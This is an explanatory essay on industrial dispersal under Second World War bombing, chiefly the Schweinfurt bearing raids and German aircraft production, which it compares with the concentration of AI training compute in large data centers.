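# Industrial dispersal under Second World War bombing and what it suggests about AI compute

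## Why industries and AI clusters concentrate, and why that invites attack

Industrial dispersal means moving production from one site to several, usually so that an enemy cannot stop it with a few attacks. German, British and Japanese manufacturers all dispersed part of their war production during the Second World War. The subject is relevant again because training artificial intelligence (AI) models now depends on a small number of very large sites, and because attackers bombed data centers in the Gulf and in Russia in 2026. The wartime record shows what governments did when bombers could reach their factories, and what they lost by doing it. It cannot by itself settle whether a state would disperse AI training sites that a rival could bomb, or how much dispersal would slow training.

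### Factories and clusters

Before 1939, factories concentrated for economic rather than military reasons. A forge or a grinding line costs about as much to set up for a small output as for a large one, so the firm that produces the most with it can charge the lowest prices. Skilled workers take years to train, and they settle near the plants that employ them, which draws the next plant to the same town. Several product lines can share one toolroom, one heat-treatment shop and one set of test rigs, while a firm that splits production between sites must buy these twice or haul half-finished parts back and forth. After decades of this, a whole economy could depend on a product made in very few places. Such a product or facility is a chokepoint. For instance, about half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants in and around Schweinfurt, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's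 *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), which summarizes the official American study of the bombing's effects.

AI faces similar pressures to concentrate. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, and a training run is the continuous computation, lasting weeks or months, that sets them. A single chip would take too long, so companies connect many thousands of chips by a fast network into a cluster. Typically, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, process different portions of the training data, and then exchange the changes they have computed so that all the copies stay the same. This exchange, called synchronization, happens at every step of the run, and if the links are slow, the chips sit idle until it finishes. Putting the chips close together keeps the wait short. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model for its users. It depends much less on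 proximity because one user's question needs only a small group of chips, which can be almost anywhere.

The need for electricity also encourages concentration. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College say a rack of AI chips needs over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors. They expect that one training run could soon need up to a gigawatt, enough for a city. Grid connections of that size are scarce, so a company that gets one has a strong reason to use its full capacity. Building on one site is also faster, because the company can repeat one design and needs only one set of permits and one power supply. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, a collection of estimates that the research organization Epoch AI makes from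 satellite images and permits.

*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the largest AI data center operating in November 2026 was the New Carlisle site, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch's analysts expect their estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time, so New Carlisle's lead over the next site, Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, could easily be a measurement error. The growth of the largest sites is much more certain than their ranking. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from the equivalent of roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026.

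A gigawatt of capacity in these figures may not all go to one training run, because a company may divide a large site among many jobs. A single site can also be several buildings. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not a network joins them, so damage to one building need not stop the rest.

Even so, Vogt and Kollars make a good case that such places attract attack. They are large, immovable, expensive and reliant on local power, water and data lines. Damage also affects every organization that depends on the site, as when Iranian strikes on three Amazon data centers in the Gulf interrupted banks and payment platforms. American air officers of the 1930s reasoned about power stations and steel mills in much the same way.

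### The theory of bombing chokepoints

Those officers taught at the Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army trained its airmen. The War Department forbade them to study foreign countries, so they analyzed the American economy and asked what an enemy would have to destroy to paralyze it. According to *Airpower in 20th Century*, faculty and students began in 1933 to look for railroad chokepoints, yards and bridges whose loss would disrupt the national network. Haywood Hansell, who taught at the school and later helped write the American air war plan, reports in *Integrating Strategy, Air Doctrines, and War Plans* that the school ranked electric power as the first target, followed by transport, fuel, food distribution and steel. A supplementary list covered a few highly concentrated factories, including makers of generators, locomotives and aluminum.

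Earlier advocates of air power, such as the Italian general Giulio Douhet, had wanted to bomb cities. Instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School regarded that as a last resort, partly on moral grounds and partly because they thought it inefficient. They argued that a modern nation depends on large industrial systems to fight and live, that these systems have critical points, that bombers can get through the defenses and hit those points, and that enough hits will bring the nation down. *Warden and the Air Corps Tactical School* (West, 1999) quotes the 1939 lectures of Major Muir Fairchild, who taught that an economy depends on every one of its elements continuing to work, and that choosing targets was a job for economists and statisticians more than for soldiers. Later writers call this the industrial web theory, since a break in one strand would shake all the others.

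The argument's weakness was that a country under attack can repair a plant, bring in spare machines, or move the work elsewhere. Hansell quotes the school's answer that any air force worthy of the name could destroy faster than the enemy could replace. No war had tested this claim, and dispersal is largely an attempt to make it false.

In August 1941 Hansell and other former instructors wrote the theory into an official plan, AWPD-1, which made German electric power, transport and oil the main targets. The Combined Bomber Offensive of 1943 applied the same reasoning to different targets. At Casablanca in January 1943 the Allies ordered their bombers to wreck the German military, industrial and economic system and undermine civilian morale. The detailed plan of June 1943 replaced submarines with the German aircraft industry as the top target and added ball bearings as a complementary one.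 British bombers, meanwhile, mostly attacked whole cities at night.

The simple form of the theory did badly in practice. The school had used peacetime daylight practice to calculate how many bombers a target needed. The Survey later found that over Germany only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. The historian Tami Davis Biddle, whose view is summarized in The Strategy Bridge's *Much Ado About Strategic Bombardment?*, argues that the Americans ended up fighting a campaign of imprecise area bombing much like the British one. German industry also had more slack than the theory allowed for. Much of it worked a single shift throughout the war, and managers could often replace a wrecked machine with one that had been partly idle. Phillip Meilinger, a retired air force pilot and historian who thinks the bombing was well worthwhile,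 concedes in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS' Eye on Europe* (2011) that the single bottlenecks the pre-war theorists predicted did not appear. It took repeated, heavy attacks on several systems to bring the economy down.

A defender of the theory can reply that the planners picked the wrong chokepoints. The Survey's analysts partly agreed. Tetraethyl lead, an additive required in high-octane fighter fuel, came from only a handful of plants, but the Allies did not grasp its importance until after the war. AWPD-1 had ranked the German power grid first, but during the campaign the air commanders passed it over because the power stations were small and widely scattered. Survey analysts later judged that a fairly small weight of bombs would have crippled the grid. They may have been right, but the bombers never made it a primary target, so the judgment remains a guess. Scattering the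 sites deterred attack, whether or not they would have survived one.

### Two kinds of dispersal

A government whose chokepoints are within an enemy's reach can try hardening, which means protecting a site where it stands with blast walls, underground halls or air defenses. Allied bombs did not penetrate the 12-foot-thick concrete roofs of Germany's submarine pens. The alternative is dispersal, which depends heavily on how the work is divided.

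A firm that builds 100 machines a month in one plant could disperse to five sites in two ways. In dispersal by duplication, each site does the whole job and builds 20 complete machines a month, so an attack that closes one site cuts output by 20 percent. In dispersal by subdivision, each site does one stage of the job. If each site makes one of five parts that every machine needs, closing one site can stop all output once the stock of its part runs out, even though the other four are undamaged. Destroying the railroad between the sites has the same effect, even if every site survives.

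Both kinds reduce output or use extra resources even when nobody bombs anything, because the work is spread out. Suppose that the five duplicate sites together make only 90 machines a month, because each needs its own toolroom and foremen. Let *q* be the chance that an attack closes one site for a given month. The single plant then produces 100(1 − *q*) machines a month on average. The five sites produce 90 − 18*q*, since a closure removes a fifth of their output. The two are equal when *q* is 10/82, or about 12 percent, so the firm does better to spread out only if the risk is higher than that. If a closed site stays shut for a year instead of a month, the break-even risk drops to roughly 1 percent a month.

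With the same efficiency loss, subdivision yields 90(1 − *q*), which is always less than the single plant's 100(1 − *q*). A firm gains from subdivision only if the small sites are harder to find or hit than the big one, or if each holds enough parts in stock to keep working through an attack on another. Averages also leave out the chance of losing everything at once, which a government at war may care about more. Duplication nearly removes that chance, at least against an attacker who can reach only one or two sites.

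Serving an AI model suits duplication, because each of several sites can hold a full copy of the finished model and answer its own users. Training a model across several sites that synchronize at every step is more like subdivision. Each site may hold a complete copy of the model, but none can take the next step until it has received updates from the others, so losing one site or link can stall them all.

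### The Survey and its weaknesses

Much of the evidence on how dispersal worked in Germany and Japan comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. The idea came largely from Fairchild, who had lectured on target selection in 1939 and was by then a general. President Roosevelt approved the survey in September 1944, and the Secretary of War set it up that November. As Meilinger recounts in Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, offered the chairmanship to Franklin D'Olier, the president of the Prudential Insurance Company. D'Olier protested that he was no aviator, and Arnold replied that this was the point. Businessmen, lawyers and bankers headed the divisions. The directors included the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, the lawyer George Ball and the financier Paul Nitze.

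Their teams followed close behind the advancing armies, and four staff members died. They inspected several hundred German plants, cities and areas, questioned thousands of Germans, and searched for documents, which they found in barns, caves, a hen house and, twice, in coffins. Where they could, they checked one kind of evidence against another. For the bearing industry, they used interviews to test the firms' own production records. The work on Europe filled about two hundred reports.

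The Survey's summary for Europe is dated 30 September 1945, less than five months after the German surrender, and its British air force figures were still provisional. The teams had no access to targets in Russian-held territory, and elsewhere they could use only the papers that had survived and been found. They also interviewed Albert Speer, the armaments minister from early 1942, who soon afterwards stood trial at Nuremberg and had reason to emphasize his own skill as an organizer. But the Survey's staff attributed the tripling of armaments output under Speer less to efficient management than to how little of its industry Germany had mobilized before.

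The air forces' interests are the hardest of these problems to correct for. Arnold had earlier asked a committee of eminent historians whether bombing could knock Germany out of the war by early 1944, and they had said it could not. When the air staff chose people for the Survey, it picked industrialists, economists and technical experts. Gentile (2000), in *Investigating Oneself*, argues that air officers who wanted an independent air force after the war framed the Survey's questions and structure to suit their own theory, which emphasised attacking a national economy, and that this shaped the answers. He concludes that scholars should read the reports as one interpretation of the past, not as raw evidence. Meilinger (2001), in *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?*, objects that examining how the Survey worked is different from measuring what the bombing did. Neither man was a disinterested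 party, since Gentile was a serving army officer and Meilinger a retired air force officer.

Galbraith, who worked on the Survey, recalled in American Heritage that the air force regarded the findings on German production as deeply harmful to its mission, and that the Survey published them only after acrimonious discussion. His memory is consistent with Gentile's account, because a sponsor can frame the questions and still dislike some of the answers. As a rough rule, the Survey's findings that bombed industries recovered deserve more trust than its analysts' claims that bombing one more target system would have brought Germany down sooner. The recovery findings were unwelcome to the air force and usually rest on monthly production records. The claims about target systems suited the air force, and no record supports them.

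## The Schweinfurt ball-bearing plants

A bearing supports a rotating shaft and lets it turn with little friction. In a ball bearing, hardened steel balls roll between one ring on the shaft and another in the housing around it. A roller bearing uses cylinders instead of balls. Engineers call both kinds antifriction bearings. In the Second World War, almost every machine with fast-moving parts needed them, from aircraft engines and tanks to the machine tools that made weapons. The German aviation industry alone used 2.4 million a month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt*.

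According to the company history *FAG—Kugelfischer Georg Schäfer AG*, demand for bearings grew as automobiles replaced bicycles early in the twentieth century, and several large manufacturers set up in Schweinfurt, a town in northern Bavaria. The town's population tripled to 50,000 between 1922 and 1943. Its firms included Kugelfischer and Vereinigte Kugellager Fabriken (VKF), which the Swedish bearing company SKF controlled. Air & Space Forces Magazine says Schweinfurt's five plants made nearly two-thirds of Germany's bearings, but the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's figure of about half is safer because its staff had the industry's own records.

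### Why planners chose bearings

American planners had identified bearings as a possible chokepoint before the war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Back to Schweinfurt* (2018). Most weapons needed bearings, and a handful of plants made them. The small number of plants also suited the size of the American force. According to the CIA's *Beginnings of Air Targeting*, the first precision bombers to reach England were so few that their commanders could attack only a small number of carefully chosen targets.

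The British Air Ministry wanted the Royal Air Force (RAF) to bomb Schweinfurt as well. Correll (2010) reports that Arthur Harris, who commanded the RAF's bombers, adamantly opposed this. The RAF had taken heavy losses early in the war trying to hit individual plants, and had mostly missed. Harris dismissed bearings and similar bottlenecks as "panacea targets."

The plan for the Combined Bomber Offensive called for an attack on Schweinfurt as soon as the Americans could send 300 bombers. Hansell, who had commanded a bomber wing in England, explains in *Execution and Evaluation* that his colleagues decided to attack before they had fighters that could escort the bombers all the way, because they feared that if they waited, the Germans would notice how exposed the plants were and disperse them.

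Cartwright's *The Schweinfurt-Regensburg Raids* quotes Speer's recollection that he had already warned Hitler on 20 September 1942 that the whole war effort depended on Schweinfurt's bearings and on tank production at Friedrichshafen. Hitler ordered more antiaircraft guns for both towns. This hardening let the plants go on producing at full speed where they stood, and eleven months later they had not moved.

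### The raids

On 17 August 1943 the Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in England, sent 146 B-17 bombers to an aircraft factory at Regensburg and 230 to Schweinfurt. According to *POINTBLANK*, in the official American history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the Regensburg force was supposed to cross the coast ten minutes ahead of the Schweinfurt force and draw off the German fighters. Bad weather over the bases delayed the Schweinfurt force, and commanders then held it back for three and a half hours so that the escort fighters could land and refuel. The Schweinfurt bombers met German fighters that were waiting for the Regensburg force to return.

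The Schweinfurt force lost 36 bombers and the Regensburg force 24. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* reverses these numbers, but the Survey and Cartwright both give 36 for Schweinfurt. Together, the two forces dropped 724 tons of bombs. Plant records show 80 high-explosive hits on the two main bearing works, and at Kugelfischer the bombs destroyed or damaged 663 machines.

The Americans returned to Schweinfurt on 14 October with 291 bombers. Their escort turned back near Aachen, about 240 miles from the British coast, and German fighters attacked from there to the target and most of the way home. Twin-engined fighters fired rockets from long range to break up the formations, and single-engined ones then picked off damaged bombers. The Germans shot down 28 bombers before the target and 60 in all. According to the Air University History Office's *‘Black Thursday’*, another 17 were fit only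 for scrap, and 600 airmen died or became prisoners. The 228 bombers that got through dropped 395 tons of high explosive and 88 tons of incendiaries. Of 1,122 high-explosive bombs, 143 fell inside the factory area and 88 hit buildings. Even so, this was the most damaging of the sixteen Allied raids on the Schweinfurt plants.

American leaders then suspended attacks beyond the range of fighter escort, as the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Black Thursday* notes. They did not attack Schweinfurt again until 24 February 1944, when long-range fighters could accompany the bombers. The Army Air Forces in World War II's *Big Week* records that 238 bombers hit the town that day and the force lost only 11. The RAF followed that night with 734 bombers, by Cartwright's count. The two attacks together were the heaviest Schweinfurt had suffered, but they did less damage to the bearing industry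 than the October raid.

Over the whole war, the Allies dropped about 12,000 tons of bombs on the bearing industry, roughly half a percent of everything they dropped on Europe.

### What happened to output

No single series covers the whole period, so the table combines several measures. The tonnages come from The Army Air Forces in World War II and cover only the balls that Kugelfischer made. The September figure for the town and the recovery in autumn 1944 come from the Survey. Cartwright takes the remaining three figures from Speer.

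| Period | Balls made at Kugelfischer | Other measures of bearing output |
|---|---|---|
| July 1943 | 140 tons | – |
| August 1943 | 69 tons | Down 38 percent after the raid (Speer) |
| September 1943 | 50 tons | Schweinfurt at 35 percent of its pre-raid level |
| October 1943 | No increase | Down 67 percent after the second raid (Speer) |
| November 1943 | First increase | – |
| After the raids of February 1944 | – | 29 percent of the pre-raid level (Speer) |
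| Autumn 1944 | – | Back to the pre-raid level |

The two September figures agree closely, since 50 tons is 36 percent of 140. Speer's 38 percent is roughly what one would expect for Germany as a whole, since the national total would fall by about a third if Schweinfurt made half the country's bearings and lost 65 percent of its output.

Speer's 67 percent for October is harder to accept as a national figure. Even a complete stop at Schweinfurt would have cut German bearing output only by half, and production there did not stop completely. Speer got his first news of the damage from a factory foreman whom the police found for him, because the other telephone lines were down. The number may be an early estimate or refer to Schweinfurt alone.

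### Why the machines survived

The October raid damaged about 10 percent of the machines, but Allied photograph interpreters estimated that it had destroyed over half of Germany's capacity to make bearings. Their photographs showed roofs and walls, and a blast that brings down a roof can leave a heavy steel machine beneath it in working order. Hansell attributes this to bombs that were too light to wreck heavy machinery. The Survey's investigators found the same pattern in most of the German factories they studied.

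Fire was more dangerous to machines than blast. The foreman told Speer that the oil baths for the bearings had fed serious fires in the machine shops, and that the damage was much worse than in August. The location of the damage also mattered, because a bearing needs both balls and rings. Losing machines in the ball department could hold up finished bearings even if the ring shops were untouched. This is why output at Schweinfurt could fall by almost two-thirds while most of the machines survived.

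Surviving machines also made dispersal possible. A firm that had lost its building could dig out a grinding machine, repair it and send it by rail to another town. If the bombs had destroyed the machines, the firm would have had to wait for new ones before restarting production anywhere.

### The German response

After the October raid the government appointed a special commissioner for bearings. The Survey calls him a "czar" with unlimited priority in requisitioning workers and materials. Speer later praised him for the repairs and for finding substitutes for bearings. The Schweinfurt plants also moved to double shifts to make up lost output. The workers and materials the commissioner took were no longer available for other war work, but the Survey's summary gives no estimate of that loss.

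Stocks were the fastest source of relief. Factories had bearings in their stores and in half-finished products, and the army held its own reserves. Sources disagree about how far these went. Speer told an interviewer that army stocks helped bridge the shortage for several months until repairs were complete. But Cartwright quotes him as saying that the search for bearings in army reserves, at other German plants and abroad had "only slight success." Hansell says some factories sent motorcycle messengers to Schweinfurt to carry back bearings in dispatch cases. By contrast, *The Army Air Forces in World War II* concludes that a lack of bearings never seriously hampered the Germans during the war.

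Both accounts can be true. Bearings come in many sizes and grades, so a country can have a large total stock while one engine plant runs out of the type it needs. The use of motorcycle messengers is good evidence of local shortages but weak evidence of a general one, because a messenger can carry only a few bearings, and a plant that needed thousands would have had to wait for a train.

Engineers also reduced the number of bearings that weapons needed. This work began after the August raid, before the government appointed its commissioner. Where they could, designers replaced scarce or high-quality bearings with simpler or more plentiful types. In some machines they used slide bearings, in which the shaft turns inside a smooth sleeve without balls or rollers. The substitutes worked, though Speer admitted that they were not as good as ball bearings. Such changes can greatly reduce demand if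 designers have been using better bearings than a machine requires, but they cannot help where the speed or load requires a ball or roller bearing.

Germany also looked for more bearings in Sweden and Switzerland. Direct exports from Sweden supplied only about a tenth of German needs, so even a large increase could not have replaced Schweinfurt. The United States tried to stop this trade by pressuring SKF. As a side effect, Time reported, output at SKF's Philadelphia plants slumped because workers had come to believe that their bearings were going to Germany.

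Dispersal was the slowest of these measures. The Germans did not move the plants after the August raid, and Cartwright points out that moving them would have held up production for many months. VKF began to move machines only after the October raid. By the time the bombers came back in February, it had moved 549 machines to new sites, or around 29 a week, and 73 percent of its machines were still in Schweinfurt. If those 549 were the other 27 percent, the firm owned about 2,000 machines, and moving them all at that pace would have taken about sixteen months.

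By the time of the February raids, VKF had moved about half of its ball department out of Schweinfurt, compared with roughly a quarter of all its machines. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* estimates that Schweinfurt was by then only about 60 percent as valuable a target as it had been in October. The raids did their worst damage in the ring departments, and the ball department lost another 10 percent of its machines.

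This was partly dispersal by duplication, since Germany now had a second place to make balls. But partial dispersal protects only the stages that have moved. Rings still came largely from Schweinfurt, so if the ring shops had stopped, the new sites could not have kept up the supply of complete bearings for long.

Dispersing the plants also reduced output. According to The Army Air Forces in World War II, the industries that Germany reorganized after the 1943 attacks lost as much production through reorganizing as through the bombs. That estimate covers the attacked industries as a group and may not hold for bearings in particular. If it is roughly right, a government that disperses industry during a bombing campaign should expect to lose about twice as much production as it would from the damage alone, while one that disperses in peacetime loses production only from the move.

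### Would repeated raids have stopped German arms production?

The Survey's staff found no evidence from the bearing firms, their customers or the officials in charge that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production. Galbraith later wrote in Outlook India that the attacks on bearing factories were "sadly useless."

The finding of no measurable effect rules out the collapse that the planners had hoped for, but not a smaller loss. Some factories might have made more weapons with a full supply of bearings, and a modest shortfall would be hard to find because total German arms output was growing for other reasons.

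Speer thought the Allies had stopped too soon. After the war, an interviewer asked him what concerted and continuous attacks on the bearing industry would have done. He replied that they would have critically weakened arms production after two months and brought it "completely to a standstill" after four. Hansell quotes this as proof that the target was well chosen. Speer's answer is consistent with the Survey, which measured the effect of a few raids with long gaps between them. Its analysts also thought that a prompt follow-up to the two 1943 raids might have made the German position critical.

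Still, Speer's forecast assumes more than the destruction of Schweinfurt. Suppose, for illustration, that German industry had one month's supply of bearings in stock and that Schweinfurt normally made half of all new ones. With the town at 35 percent of normal output, as in September 1943, the country would be short by about a third of a month's supply every month, and the stock would last three months. If redesign cut demand by 10 percent, the stock would last more than four. If Schweinfurt stopped altogether, it would last two months, or two and a half with the redesign. Even then, plants elsewhere would be making half of the old total.

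A standstill would therefore have required attacks on the other plants too, and Speer spoke of five or six targets. The Steyr works in Austria made between 10 and 15 percent of Germany's bearings, and there were other plants at Stuttgart and at Erkner, near Berlin. The Americans tried to bomb Stuttgart's aircraft and bearing factories on 6 September 1943, but cloud hid the factories and most of the bombers attacked other targets. Forty-five bombers failed to return.

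Speer had made a similar forecast before. After the RAF burned much of Hamburg in the summer of 1943, he told Hitler that more attacks like it might bring the war to a rapid end. The RAF went on to wreck one large German city after another, and war production kept rising until the autumn of 1944. The Survey does note that no later raid had the same shock effect as Hamburg, so his condition was never quite met. But he tended to underestimate how well his own ministry could improvise, and he may have done so again in his claim about bearings.

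### The cost of going back

In September 1943 the Eighth Air Force had an average of 373 heavy bombers with crews ready for combat. Between 8 and 14 October it lost 148 bombers on four missions, about 40 percent of the September average. It lost 60 of these in the October raid on Schweinfurt, a fifth of the bombers it sent on that raid.

If the Americans had attacked Schweinfurt once a month for the next four months and lost as many each time, they would have lost 240 bombers and about 2,400 men. Raids every two weeks would have doubled those losses. Either way, they would also have lost bombers and men on other missions, including those against the remaining bearing plants. The United States could replace the aircraft, and in February 1944 the Eighth Air Force sent out over 1,000 bombers in one day. It would have been harder to persuade crews to keep flying when one bomber in five did not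 come back.

The defenses might also have grown stronger. Fairchild Air Force Base states in a historical article that the bombers faced over 800 fighters in October, compared with 300 in August. The Air University History Office counts only 300 in October. The larger number may include every fighter available to defend Germany that day. Both sources agree that the defenders could inflict losses the attackers could not sustain.

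It is uncertain how many raids would have been enough. The best comparison is the synthetic oil plant at Leuna, which Allied bombers attacked 22 times in 1944 and 1945. The attacks held its average output to 9 percent of capacity, but they took 6,552 bomber flights. At October's loss rate, that many flights would have meant losing about 1,350 bombers. Schweinfurt would probably have taken fewer flights, because Leuna was partly running again within about ten days of the first attack, whereas ball output at Kugelfischer did not start to rise for more than two months. Even a third as many flights would have meant losing more bombers than the Eighth Air Force had ready in September 1943.

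Weather was almost as serious an obstacle as the German fighters, because crews had to see a factory to hit it. In the first trials of radar bombing through cloud that autumn, even the better-placed formations missed by an average of half a mile to a mile. Commanders had been planning a concentrated series of attacks on German aircraft and bearing plants since November 1943, but cloud repeatedly forced them to cancel it before it began on 20 February 1944. Two days later, bad weather prevented a force bound for Schweinfurt from assembling over its own bases, and it abandoned the mission. Weather probably made a monthly schedule impossible that winter, whatever losses the Americans were willing to accept.

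The RAF could have helped bomb Schweinfurt in 1943. Its bombers flew at night, so they did not depend on daylight escorts, and they attacked the town in force in February 1944. But Harris refused in 1943, which ruled out the only option that might have kept up the pressure while the Americans waited for long-range fighters. It is unclear how much the RAF would have achieved. A night attack could burn large parts of a town, and fire was the main threat to machine tools, but the crews would have struggled to find the plants themselves. When the RAF returned in April 1944, it lost around 9 percent of its force.

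The Allies also overestimated the damage they had done. General Arnold told reporters after the October raid, "Now we have got Schweinfurt." Some industrial analysts argued for attacking again soon, but air force headquarters in England and Washington generally believed the job was finished. Better information about the damage to the machines would have strengthened the case for another attack, but the bombers would still have lacked clear weather and a fighter escort.

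Speer was probably right that one or two more successful raids in November or December 1943 would have caused serious shortages of some bearings. His claim of a standstill after four months is much less likely to be right. That would have required repeated hits on several plants, in winter, when the attackers could not reliably reach one of them.

### What the pause allowed

The 133 days between the October and February raids gave the Germans time to repair, redesign and move. Moving depended most on the length of the pause, because machines produce nothing in transit and a firm under constant attack needs every working machine. Stocks and redesign gave the Germans extra time whether or not the bombers returned. If VKF had moved its machines at a steady pace, it would have relocated only about 130 of them, or 6 percent, by the middle of November, so nearly the whole firm would still have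 been in Schweinfurt if the bombers had attacked then.

According to The Army Air Forces in World War II, Germany reorganized the industry so thoroughly during the pause that any further effort to destroy it was doomed to fail. That is hard to reconcile with the history's own finding that almost three-quarters of VKF's machines were still in the town in February. Speer thought that one or two more raids soon after February would have finished the industry, and was amazed that they did not come. Cartwright explains that this was partly because Allied commanders wrongly assumed Germany had by then built many more bearing plants elsewhere. The dispersal was only about a quarter complete, but the Allies' belief in it helped protect the machines that had not yet moved.

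## German aircraft production

The February 1944 raids on Schweinfurt were part of a week of attacks aimed mainly at aircraft factories. The aircraft industry dispersed much further than the bearing makers, and its records allow a closer estimate of what it lost by dispersing. Most of the evidence comes from the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947).

### An industry laid out for bombing

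When Hitler came to power in 1933, Germany had only a few small aircraft companies. Hermann Göring's Air Ministry paid for new plants and brought shipbuilders and locomotive makers into the business. It planned for air attack from the beginning, placing the new factories in open country, well outside the towns. Except in rare cases, no building could cover more than about 75,000 square feet, roughly the area of a soccer field, so a typical plant was a group of buildings spread over 30 or 40 acres. Horace Gilbert, a professor of business economics who had worked on the Survey's aircraft study, wrote in *The Air Offensive Against Germany* (1946) that a plant usually had two production centers for each part.

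Dr. Frydag, who headed the industry's main committee for aircraft, estimated that plants with spaced-out buildings were 20 to 25 percent less efficient than one large building would have been. If he was right, the spacing made production less efficient for years before heavy bombers could reach most of the plants.

Companies also duplicated each other's production. Messerschmitt designed the Me 109 fighter, but the Erla company in Leipzig and a state-owned plant at Wiener Neustadt in Austria built it too. Each had copies of the same jigs, the steel frames that hold parts in position during assembly, and checked them regularly against a master set, so one company could use another's parts. When bombing cut off Focke-Wulf's only source of tail assemblies in May 1944, the committee for its FW 190 fighter sent it identical ones from the reserves of two other firms.

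Like much of German industry, the aircraft makers had a great deal of slack, and until early 1943 they used less than half their capacity. In theory, if an enemy had destroyed half the plants, the other half could have made just as many aircraft by adding a second shift. The slack resulted more from low production targets than from foresight. Field Marshal Erhard Milch, who ran aircraft procurement, recalled that at a meeting in 1942 the air force chief of staff said he would not know what to do with more than 360 fighters a month.

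In 1942 the Air Ministry completed a plan to disperse the whole industry but did not carry it out. The High Command disliked the plan because it was defensive, and industrialists objected that dispersal was inefficient and expensive. Focke-Wulf was an exception. British raids on Bremen in 1940 and 1941 convinced its president, Kurt Tank, to move production to four towns east and southeast of Berlin, beyond the range of bombers based in Britain. The move protected the company only until the bombers could fly further. On 9 October 1943 American bombers wrecked its new assembly plant at Marienburg in East Prussia.

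### The attacks of February 1944

Between 20 and 25 February 1944, American bombers hit 23 plants that made airframes (aircraft without their engines and equipment) and three that made engines. At night the RAF bombed five cities with aircraft or bearing factories. The Americans lost 226 heavy bombers and about 2,600 men, and the RAF lost 157 bombers.

*The Army Air Forces in World War II* reports the Survey's estimate that the bombs damaged or destroyed 75 percent of the buildings in plants that made 90 percent of German aircraft. Its figures for individual plants show that the effect on output varied.

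| Plant | Damage | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Messerschmitt, Regensburg | Nearly every building | From 435 aircraft in January to 135 in March; four months to get back to schedule |
| Messerschmitt, Augsburg | About 30 buildings destroyed, almost a third of machine tools damaged | Capacity down about 35 percent; full production in just over a month |
| Gothaer Waggonfabrik, Gotha | Almost every building, but few machine tools | Six to seven weeks' production lost, or about 140 aircraft |
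| A.T.G., Leipzig | Heavy structural damage | Slightly more than a month's production lost |

At Erla's plants in Leipzig, the bombs destroyed about 40 finished aircraft and killed some 450 workers, who had taken cover in trenches and poor shelters.

As at Schweinfurt, machines survived in buildings that were destroyed. Gotha lost less output to machine damage than to the time spent clearing fallen girders off the machines. Final assembly was even easier to restart, because it needed few heavy machines and crews could do it in almost any large shed. The jigs were bolted together and not permanently fixed to the floor, so workers could replace a damaged section or move the whole frame elsewhere.

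National output recovered within weeks and then rose sharply. The table gives monthly averages from the US Strategic Bombing Survey, which took the actual figures from Air Ministry records.

| Period | All aircraft | Single-engine fighters | Allied estimate of single-engine fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 1943 | 1,985 | 753 | 595 |
| July–December 1943 | 2,172 | 851 | 645 |
| January–June 1944 | 2,811 | 1,581 | 655 |

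Germany produced about 2,000 aircraft in February 1944, a poor month, and more than twice as many in July. Allied analysts assumed that wrecked buildings meant lost output, as they had after the Schweinfurt raids. They also knew too little about the work that had moved elsewhere, and they thought fighter production had barely changed. As a result, the Allies often failed to send bombers back to plants that a second raid might have put out of action.

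The February 1944 raids set the industry back by about two months, less than the three months lost to the much lighter attacks of August and October 1943. By February some of the work had already moved, and the government was about to give fighter production priority over almost everything else.

### The Fighter Staff

Milch had struggled all winter to get enough materials from Speer's armaments ministry. In late February he and Speer set up the Fighter Staff, an emergency body with authority from Hitler to increase fighter production. Milch led it for only a few days before Otto Saur, a Speer official whom Hitler favored, replaced him.

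Saur raised the working week from 50–60 hours to 72. Between March and September 1944 the plants ran seven days a week. Employees who worked the full hours received extra meat, cigarettes and cognac. Teams waited in Berlin to travel to bombed plants and restart them. Saur also threatened to send plant managers to the Dachau concentration camp, and some of those who missed their schedules were arrested.

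The Survey's staff did not believe that a new administration could double aircraft production in five months by such means, and their explanation is convincing. An aircraft takes months to pass through production. The government had ordered large increases in August and October 1943, so the materials were already on their way when Saur took over. The autumn raids had mostly hit final assembly, leaving a surplus of parts from earlier stages that Saur's staff then assembled into aircraft. They also moved effort from early stages of production to later ones and kept few parts as spares, which raised the count of new aircraft but reduced later output and repairs.

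The staff's other task was to carry out a general dispersal order, which the government finally issued in late February. This conflicted with the first task, since machines could not produce anything while they were being moved. Saur planned to break up 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones, and about 300 were in use when the war ended. Gilbert writes that the 27 plants moved to 329 locations in March and April 1944 alone. That is close enough to 300 to suggest that the full 729 were only ever planned. Engine makers moved from 51 plants to 249 locations between April and August.

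Companies had to find their own premises, such as textile mills and streetcar sheds. Where possible, they first worked extra shifts to stockpile enough parts to last through the move. The state could commandeer buildings, give the moves priority on the railroads, and order workers to go with their machines. A government without those powers would have dispersed production more slowly or lost more output during the moves.

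The new system used both kinds of dispersal. It duplicated work, since each part was supposed to come from more than one place and several sites did final assembly. It also subdivided work, since most sites now did only one stage, sometimes hundreds of miles from the next.

The duplication was incomplete. Until the autumn of 1943, Bosch in Stuttgart was almost the only source of magnetos, which supply the spark in an aircraft engine. The Survey's staff thought that bombing Bosch before September could have delayed the aircraft program by several months. The Air Ministry then ordered at least two sources for every item, and Bosch split its Stuttgart work among 70 local shops and moved some of it east. But until the end of the war, one company remained the only final producer of the armored hose used in every type of aircraft. Such chokepoints survived mainly because Allied intelligence could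 not find them.

### Messerschmitt's dispersal

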